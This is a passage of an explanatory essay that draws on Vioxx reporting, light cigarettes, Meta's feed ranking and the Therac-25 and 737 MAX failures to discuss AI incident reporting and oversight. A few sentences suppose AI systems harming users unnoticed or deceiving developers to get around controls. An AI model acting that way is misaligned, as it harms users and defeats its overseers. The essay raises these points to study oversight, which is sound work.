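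Most side effects never reach these databases. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If doctors left out 94% of side effects of every kind, the ratio in the example would stay near 3, but the 30 heart attack reports would shrink to about two, too few to count as a signal. Selective under-reporting is worse. If doctors reported only 5 of the 30 heart attacks, because heart attacks seemed normal in elderly patients, but reported every other side effect, the ratio would fall to about 0.5 and the drug would appear to protect the heart.

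Something like this seems to have happened with Vioxx (rofecoxib). Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's worldwide database of reports using a more elaborate version of the reporting ratio. The link between rofecoxib and heart attacks crossed their threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the publicity.

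Patadia and colleagues ran a similar search on the health records of about 30 million people in four European countries. Doctors and hospitals record heart attacks whether or not they suspect a drug. The signal appeared in these records in the third quarter of 2000, though an investigator at the time would probably have seen it six months to a year later because records take time to become available.

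Both these researchers and Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew what they were looking for, so their results make early detection look easier than it was. It is also hard to use health records to separate a drug's effect from differences between the people who take it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied two methods to the same British records. The first compared rofecoxib use in people who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with use in similar patients who did not. It found an 18% increase in risk, with a signal after three years. The second compared each affected patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with their own earlier use, which removes the effect of traits that stay constant in each person, such as genes. It found an 83% increase, with a signal after two years, although growing sales of a drug can inflate this method's results.

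Randomised trials avoid much of this trouble because chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. Large record databases can reveal a suspicious pattern quickly, and a trial can then test it. The FDA set up such a database, Sentinel, in 2008, and by 2016 it covered 178 million people. Even with better surveillance, Vioxx might have stayed on the market for a while, because the people responsible for the drug found a reason not to believe VIGOR, the randomised trial that revealed the problem in 2000.

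### Incident reports for AI

AI has no equivalent of this system yet, though governments have begun to require some reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system modelled on those for medicines, vehicles and aircraft. It would let a regulator learn about harms that nobody had predicted, and it would put little burden on developers until something went wrong. They proposed mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, covering a narrow list of harms at first, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes brought in so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. They acknowledged that doctors often fail to report vaccine reactions even when the law requires it, and that incident reports can't replace randomised trials or large studies.

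California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also send reports to the office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report.

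Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, normally within 15 days. The rules for those systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for most systems until as late as December 2027.

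An AI system that did harm in the way Vioxx did could easily fall outside all these rules. For example, a popular chatbot might make its users slightly less likely to see a doctor about chest pain. Some of them would die of heart attacks, and their families would have no reason to suspect the chatbot. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The deaths in this example would be thousands of separate incidents. The law covers a model's deception outside tests only when the model deceives its developer to get around controls, not when it deceives a user.

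The European definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a single death. But makers of high-risk systems have to report an incident only after somebody becomes aware of it and sees a likely link to the AI. Voluntary reports from users have the same weakness. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is probably even more sensitive to publicity than the Vioxx reports were, because it gathers incidents from the news.

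Combining reports from different uses of the same model would help reveal some hidden errors. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. In each task, staff only occasionally notice missing information. When the hospital pools the three sets of complaints, it finds that the model drops details whenever the input is too long. This works only if staff notice at least some of the omissions, and a patient who sees only the discharge instructions would probably notice none.

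To detect harm that users never notice, developers could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and compare what happens to them afterwards. This would be much cheaper than a drug trial, because the developer already controls which version each user gets. But the comparison would have to measure outcomes such as debts, missed diagnoses or hospital visits, since users often approve of AI conversations that harm them. Banks and hospitals hold most of the records of these outcomes. Linking them to the conversations held by developers would require users' consent or strong privacy protections, and some users would reasonably refuse.

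## Cigarettes and social media feeds designed against their users

Merck would have earned more from a version of Vioxx that did not cause heart attacks. Cigarette makers had less reason to want a safer product, because the addiction that harmed their customers also kept them buying. In 2006, a court found that the big American companies had deliberately sustained that addiction and lied about smoking for 50 years. American states have since accused social media companies of something similar, although the evidence of harm is weaker and much more disputed.

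### How "light" cigarettes passed the test

People smoke mainly for the nicotine, but most of the damage comes from toxic gases and from tar, the sticky particles in the smoke. Smokers who get too little nicotine from a cigarette tend to inhale more deeply or light another. In 1972 William Dunn, a scientist at Philip Morris, advised colleagues to think of a pack as a container for a day's supply of nicotine and each cigarette as a dispenser for one dose. Cigarette makers controlled the dose through the tobacco blend, the paper, the filter and additives such as ammonia.

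From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, rated cigarettes for tar and nicotine with a smoking machine, which took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Makers could lower a brand's rating by punching tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. They sold these cigarettes as "light" or "low tar".

The machine left the holes open, but smokers often cover some of them with their lips or fingers. Suppose that half of each machine puff is air, so the machine draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke instead of 35. If a smoker covers half the holes, roughly a quarter of the puff is air, and a puff of 47 millilitres contains as much smoke as the machine would draw from a cigarette without holes. The smoker then gets the usual nicotine and tar from a cigarette with half the official rating. Volkswagen had to write software to recognise its emissions test,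 but cigarette makers didn't need to detect theirs, because smokers who crave nicotine take larger puffs to get it, while the machine's puff stays the same.

The industry had known for years that people often smoked more light cigarettes to get enough nicotine, according to the court findings described in the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling*. By 2005 light and low-tar brands made up about 83% of American sales. The deception probably harmed cautious smokers most, some of whom would otherwise have quit. Light cigarettes may even have carried a higher risk than older ones of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of the disease, and found suggestive evidence that ventilated filters had contributed.

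### The Philip Morris ruling

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime. In August 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against Philip Morris, Reynolds American, Lorillard and British American Tobacco, but not against the smaller company Liggett. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her as writing that the companies "suppressed research", destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to perpetuate addiction. An appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2009.

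The remedies were modest for such a finding. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court held in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures against future wrongdoing. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "mild". Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* also made the companies publish corrections on five subjects, including how they had designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. After years of appeals, the corrections ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts. The companies also had to keep internal documents from earlier lawsuits public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, and this requirement may have the most lasting value.

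Congress separately banned the word "light" on cigarette packs starting in June 2010, but the holes in the filters remained legal. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Connolly and Alpert (2014) found that a year after the ban, 92% of smokers could still easily identify their usual brand.

### What reduced smoking

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Governments tried many measures over that period, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

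Warnings try to change the user's behavior, and the evidence that they work is mixed. Canada put large pictures of diseased organs on cigarette packs in 2001. Gospodinov and Irvine (2004) found no significant effect on the share of Canadians who smoked, while Huang, Chaloupka and Fong (2014), with more years of data, estimated a fall of 3 to 5 percentage points. In the United States, warnings also made it harder for some smokers to sue, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the federal warning law blocked some lawsuits claiming that cigarette makers had not warned smokers properly.

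Age limits can reduce teenage smoking. England raised the legal age for buying cigarettes from 16 to 18 in October 2007, and Fidler and West (2010) found that smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds then fell from 23.7% to 16.6%, a drop three times as large in percentage points as the one among adults. But Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002), reviewing American studies, found no relationship between how well shops obeyed age limits and how many teenagers smoked. Many teenage smokers presumably got their cigarettes from older friends.

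The evidence for higher prices is stronger. In *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999), the World Bank estimated that a 10% price rise reduces smoking by about 4% in rich countries. If the same relationship held for larger increases, doubling the price would cut consumption by about a quarter (2^−0.4 ≈ 0.76). A tax also needs no cooperation from cigarette companies and no judgement about which smokers to trust, although it takes most from poor smokers who can't quit. The World Bank estimated that a complete ban on advertising and promotion reduces smoking by around 7%. Partial bans did little, because companies moved their spending to whatever was still legal. After Australia required plain packs with bigger warnings in 2012, a government review credited the change with 0.55 percentage points of the fall in smoking over the next three years, about a quarter of the total.

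Governments have rarely tried to make cigarettes less addictive. Donny and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 840 smokers to their usual brand or to one of several experimental cigarettes for six weeks. Smokers given the cigarettes with the least nicotine, 0.4 milligrams per gram of tobacco, were smoking about 15 a day by the end, compared with 22 for those who kept their usual brand. Unlike light cigarettes, these contained too little nicotine for smokers to make up the shortfall by taking bigger puffs. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a nicotine limit of 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco.

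### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed is a list of posts, and the company has to decide their order. Companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so most of them rank posts by predicted engagement. For each post that a user might see, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of several actions, such as liking the post, commenting on it or watching to the end. The software then calculates

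score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the probability of one action and each w is the weight that the company gives it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The weights strongly affect which posts appear first. Facebook changed its formula in 2018, and internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* show that a like then earned one point and a substantial comment 30. Angry comments earned as many points as friendly ones. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. A provocative political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94 and appears first.

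The formula has no term for whether the user is glad to have seen the post. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts that attacked political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Developers who train AI systems on users' approval run a similar risk.

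*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) reports that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many people evidently use the app partly because they would miss out if they left alone, which weakens a company's defense that nobody has to use its app.

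A social media feed can harm its users without any engineer intending it. A ranking model trained to hold people's attention may end up promoting posts that make them anxious, because anxiety keeps them looking, much as a misaligned AI might reach its developer's goal in a damaging way. The harm is no longer accidental once the company learns what the ranking does and keeps it anyway.

### What Meta knew

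In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released thousands of pages of the company's internal research. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had this problem, and that body image was the exception among 12 issues in the research. The reply is fair but limited, and people are also poor judges of what causes their moods.

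A later disclosure, in court filings made public in November 2025, is harder to explain away. The filings describe a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said the method was flawed, and it did have a weakness, since the participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

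The states that sued Meta in 2023 also complained about its published statistics. In late 2021 Meta reported that posts that broke its bullying rules made up about 0.05% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey the same year, about 28% of users said they had seen bullying there in the past week. Both figures could be true. Someone who looks at 100 posts a day sees 700 a week, and the chance that at least one of them breaks the rules is 1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰, or about 30%. Like a cigarette's tar rating, the published number is an accurate measurement that misleads people about what users are exposed to.

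Recalls and drug reports rely heavily on the maker. That works fairly well when the maker gains nothing from the fault and mainly wants to avoid the expense of fixing it. When the harmful feature brings in the revenue, more testing by the maker can give it more to hide. Laws that make AI developers report their own incidents have the same weakness if the harmful behaviour also keeps users coming back. Outsiders learned about nicotine and Instagram mainly from lawsuits and whistleblowers.

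### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

Smoking is known to kill, but researchers still disagree about whether social media feeds have made teenagers ill. The findings of the best studies on each side appear closer than the public argument suggests.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is one of the strongest studies finding that social media harms its users. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so the study could compare students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. In a study of about 35,000 adult users, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, and their mood improved by 0.06 and 0.04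 standard deviations respectively. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt adds that depression among teenagers rose sharply after about 2012, when smartphones became common.

On the other side, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, an association similar to that of eating potatoes. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

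Each side has good objections to the other's evidence. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) objected that the potato comparison mixed social media with television and games, and girls with boys, which could hide a larger effect on girls who use Instagram heavily. Haidt also objected that Ferguson's average included breaks of about a day, when people might feel worse because they miss the app. Sceptics can reply that Facebook had no ranked feed in 2005 and that its first users were university students, not 13-year-olds.

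An effect of 0.085 standard deviations would be trivial for most people, but it could still leave many more teenagers needing treatment. If teenagers' distress follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10% need treatment, shifting the whole curve by that amount would put about 11.6% over the same line, or 16,000 more in every million. This assumes that an effect measured in college students applies to younger people, which nobody has shown. A doctor would not notice the increase, just as doctors did not notice the extra heart attacks from Vioxx. Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, made the related point to Fortune that when a child is harmed through their own screen, even the family and doctors may never learn the cause. Small average harm seems likely, and serious harm to some teenagers is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence on smoking was by 1964.

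### The settlement with Meta

The states' case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and had lied about the risks, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied in court that the company had hidden safety information, according to *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). The two sides settled the next day, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

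Meta (2026) put the cost of settling at about $18 billion over ten years, for 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states' total of $17.1 billion leaves out Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits on teenagers' use and each paying a matching sum. Florida, which refused to join, called the money "peanuts". Even the full amount averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, which Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives as $201 billion.

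The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocks both between midnight and 6am, unless a parent agrees otherwise. Direct messages are exempt. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, mute most notifications during school hours and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block increases from six hours to nine.

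Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised ranking, but the ranked feed remains the default. Infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly, also remains, and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports critics' complaints about this. Most of the new rules limit how long teenagers spend with the product but leave its central mechanism unchanged. They also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. This is a form of vetting, though its purpose is to find the people who need protection. It may not be very reliable. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing on facial hair. Checking children's ages also tends to mean checking everyone's.

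An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to raw data, staff and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. This part of the deal best fits a maker with something to hide. The auditor's recommendations are mostly not binding, but Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would have to trust officials whose states receive money from Meta every year for a decade.

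New Mexico stayed out of the deal because it had already beaten Meta in state court. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, comparing the apps to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The settlement's limit is stricter, at two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month. But Gioino reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the state's protections stronger overall, partly because they ban romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

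Enforcement in New Mexico is uncertain too. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the changes, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The court will supervise compliance, but Swift (2026) points out that New Mexico did not get an independent auditor. Biedscheid also did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, because restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that use them.

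The same worry about rivals explains the conditional payment. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a rule that covers one company may only move the harm elsewhere. Keller (2026) objects in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Meta is in effect paying states a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, an arrangement for which she found no precedent. TikTok soon copied the idea, settling with Alabama in September for $116.2 million and promising another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

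A law could bind every company at once, and Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly all the state attorneys general have asked Congress for further protections. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech is an obstacle that legislators did not face with cigarette taxes. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports the criticism that courts would strike down some of the deal's terms if a statute imposed them.

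## How the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX defeated trained operators

Radiotherapy operators and airline pilots train for their work, unlike smokers and Instagram users, but their training did not prevent the Therac-25 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and in the best-documented cases its display showed a low dose or none. In October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed two airliners into dives that killed 346 people.

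### A radiotherapy machine that relied on software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a narrow beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

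*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated them, so parts of the story are missing.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer, had fitted the earlier Therac-20 with hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. It left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and excluded any that remained. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the number.

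### Fast typing and a counter that overflowed

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, entered a prescription for 180 rads of electrons (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Most of her patients were treated with X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed return to move through the other fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready.

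The Therac-25's software stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in two bytes. One routine used one byte to position the turntable. Another used the other byte to set the beam's strength, then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. The software was supposed to check for edits during those eight seconds, but it stopped checking after the first pass and missed later edits. When the operator corrected the mode from X-ray to electron, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed at X-ray strength, while her screen displayed the corrected prescription.

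The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on its side explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The dose display showed 6 units of the 202 the operator had requested, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the detector. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up for help when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

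AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and the overdose killed a second patient within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked her to repeat what she had done. According to Leveson and Turner, he had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the fault reliably. An engineer at AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. Experience had made the Tyler operator quick, so her skill probably made the accident more likely.

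Another fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was getting ready, its software ran a set-up routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was above zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator pressed "set" just as the counter was at zero, with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April of complications. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a constant above zero.

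Hospitals had used these machines for thousands of hours without an accident, and ordinary testing could easily have missed both faults. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault that caused the Tyler accidents, but it also had the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which set off the fault. The interlocks stopped the beam from turning on, so the students hurt nobody, whereas the experienced operator in Tyler had no interlocks to protect patients from the same fault.

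### What the operator and the patient each knew

Error messages on the Therac-25 often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 malfunctions related to the dose rate. After most malfunctions, the operator could press a single key to continue, up to five times in a row. AECL itself believed the machine was safer than it was, and the operator in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

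The patients had better evidence of the overdoses than the operators did, because they felt the burns. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. She later lost a breast and the use of an arm. The following month, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose" five times, and the operator tried again after each of the first four. The patient described a tingling electric shock. AECL's technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

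AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault but suspected a faulty switch. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Engineers can reach such figures by multiplying failure rates. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 uses and nothing can defeat both at once, they will fail together only once in ten billion uses. But a mistake in software that controls both safeguards can defeat them together.

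Because of AECL's claimed figure, staff at Yakima did not suspect the machine when a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, a year before the overdose there that AECL traced to the counter. They X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986 AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about Hamilton. Hager said that AECL's staff told him a month later that they knew of no overdoses.

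The operator is the user here, and the patient is a third party. The operator was not physically injured, but her work had harmed someone and nothing on the screen had told her so. Without Hager's experiment, the clearest pattern in the Tyler accidents would have been that she was at the controls both times. British courts later trusted an accounting system over the sub-postmasters who used it, and convicted them as a result.

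After the Tyler overdoses, AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or the danger. After the second Yakima overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment on the machine. The suspension lasted until August 1987. The final repairs included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor that showed operators where the turntable was. AECL also replaced the coded messages with meaningful ones. Leveson and Turner credit the hospitals' physicists with driving the process because they compared notes and pressed for hardware safeguards.

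Decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still trusted software too much, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

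The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold. It then tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading was still high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again after five seconds.

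The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, correcting the aircraft's path did not change the reading, so the software kept lowering the nose. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. From March 2016 Boeing revised it to also work at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation.

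Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and kept this rating after the change. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". Pilots following it flip two cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor and then turn a wheel by hand. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) describes the Indonesian investigators' report, which discusses Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds.

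Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced a moving stabiliser but none of the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off in a two-month-old 737 MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, as it does to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. They corrected it several times before they noticed the pattern. The captain used the cut-out switches to cut power to the trim motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit also helped, and the crew landed safely.

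The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610. The same alarms began, and the pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. MCAS activated when the crew raised the flaps. They lowered the flaps again, which stopped it, but raised them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

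On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa and read 59 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain corrected only part of the movement. After MCAS activated again, the crew discussed the cut-out switches and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail makes the manual wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electric movements of the stabiliser, which suggests that somebody had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died.

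The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB attributed this partly to the number of alarms. A runaway stabiliser, unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes each have their own checklist, and the pilots had no indication of which to do first.

### Why the pilots did not know about MCAS

The captain of Lion Air 610 had more than 5,000 hours on the type and the co-pilot more than 4,000. Indonesian investigators said in a statement, reported in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS. Examiners therefore could not have tested the pilots on it.

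Boeing had a commercial reason to leave MCAS out of the manual. Airlines save money when pilots who already fly one model can move to the next without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required that training. Albright (2019) notes in *Lion Air 610* that MCAS let Boeing avoid both additional pilot training and a new type certificate. Giving MCAS its own chapter in the manual would have weakened Boeing's argument that the MAX flew like its predecessor.

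Congressional investigators spent 18 months examining the 737 MAX, and their main findings included production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. As a result, the group's report on the MAX did not mention MCAS. A regulator that licenses operators can normally learn about a machine's hazards from its maker, but the deception prevented that in this case.

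### Whether better airmanship or maintenance could have saved the aircraft

Albright, who writes for professional pilots, worries that blaming Boeing will obscure the need for better pilot training. The crew of 28 October are good evidence for this view, since they faced the same fault and landed. Some of the Indonesian investigators' conclusions, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, also support it. The investigators found poor manual flying, checklist use and communication on flight 610. The airline had seen the same weaknesses during training.

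Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and their American and French counterparts took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments, as Flightradar24 reports. Both agencies considered the crew's errors an important contributing factor but did not dispute Boeing's role, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB also objected that Boeing had told every MAX operator about MCAS four months before the flight.

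These criticisms seem fair, and a better crew might well have saved either aircraft. But thousands of pilots would fly the MAX, and its design had to be safe with the weaker ones. Only one of the three crews that met the fault landed safely, and their success did not protect the next flight. The captain reported some of the alarms after landing, but he did not record in the aircraft's log that the control column had shaken or that the crew had used the runaway stabiliser procedure. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked the information they needed, and the defect remained.

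Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash. A repair shop had miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor, and investigators could not establish that mechanics had tested it properly after installing it. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would also have helped, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. In the second crash, in Ethiopia, the NTSB concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. Mechanics can't prevent that, so software that relies on one exposed sensor will eventually receive a bad reading.

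### Repairs and court cases

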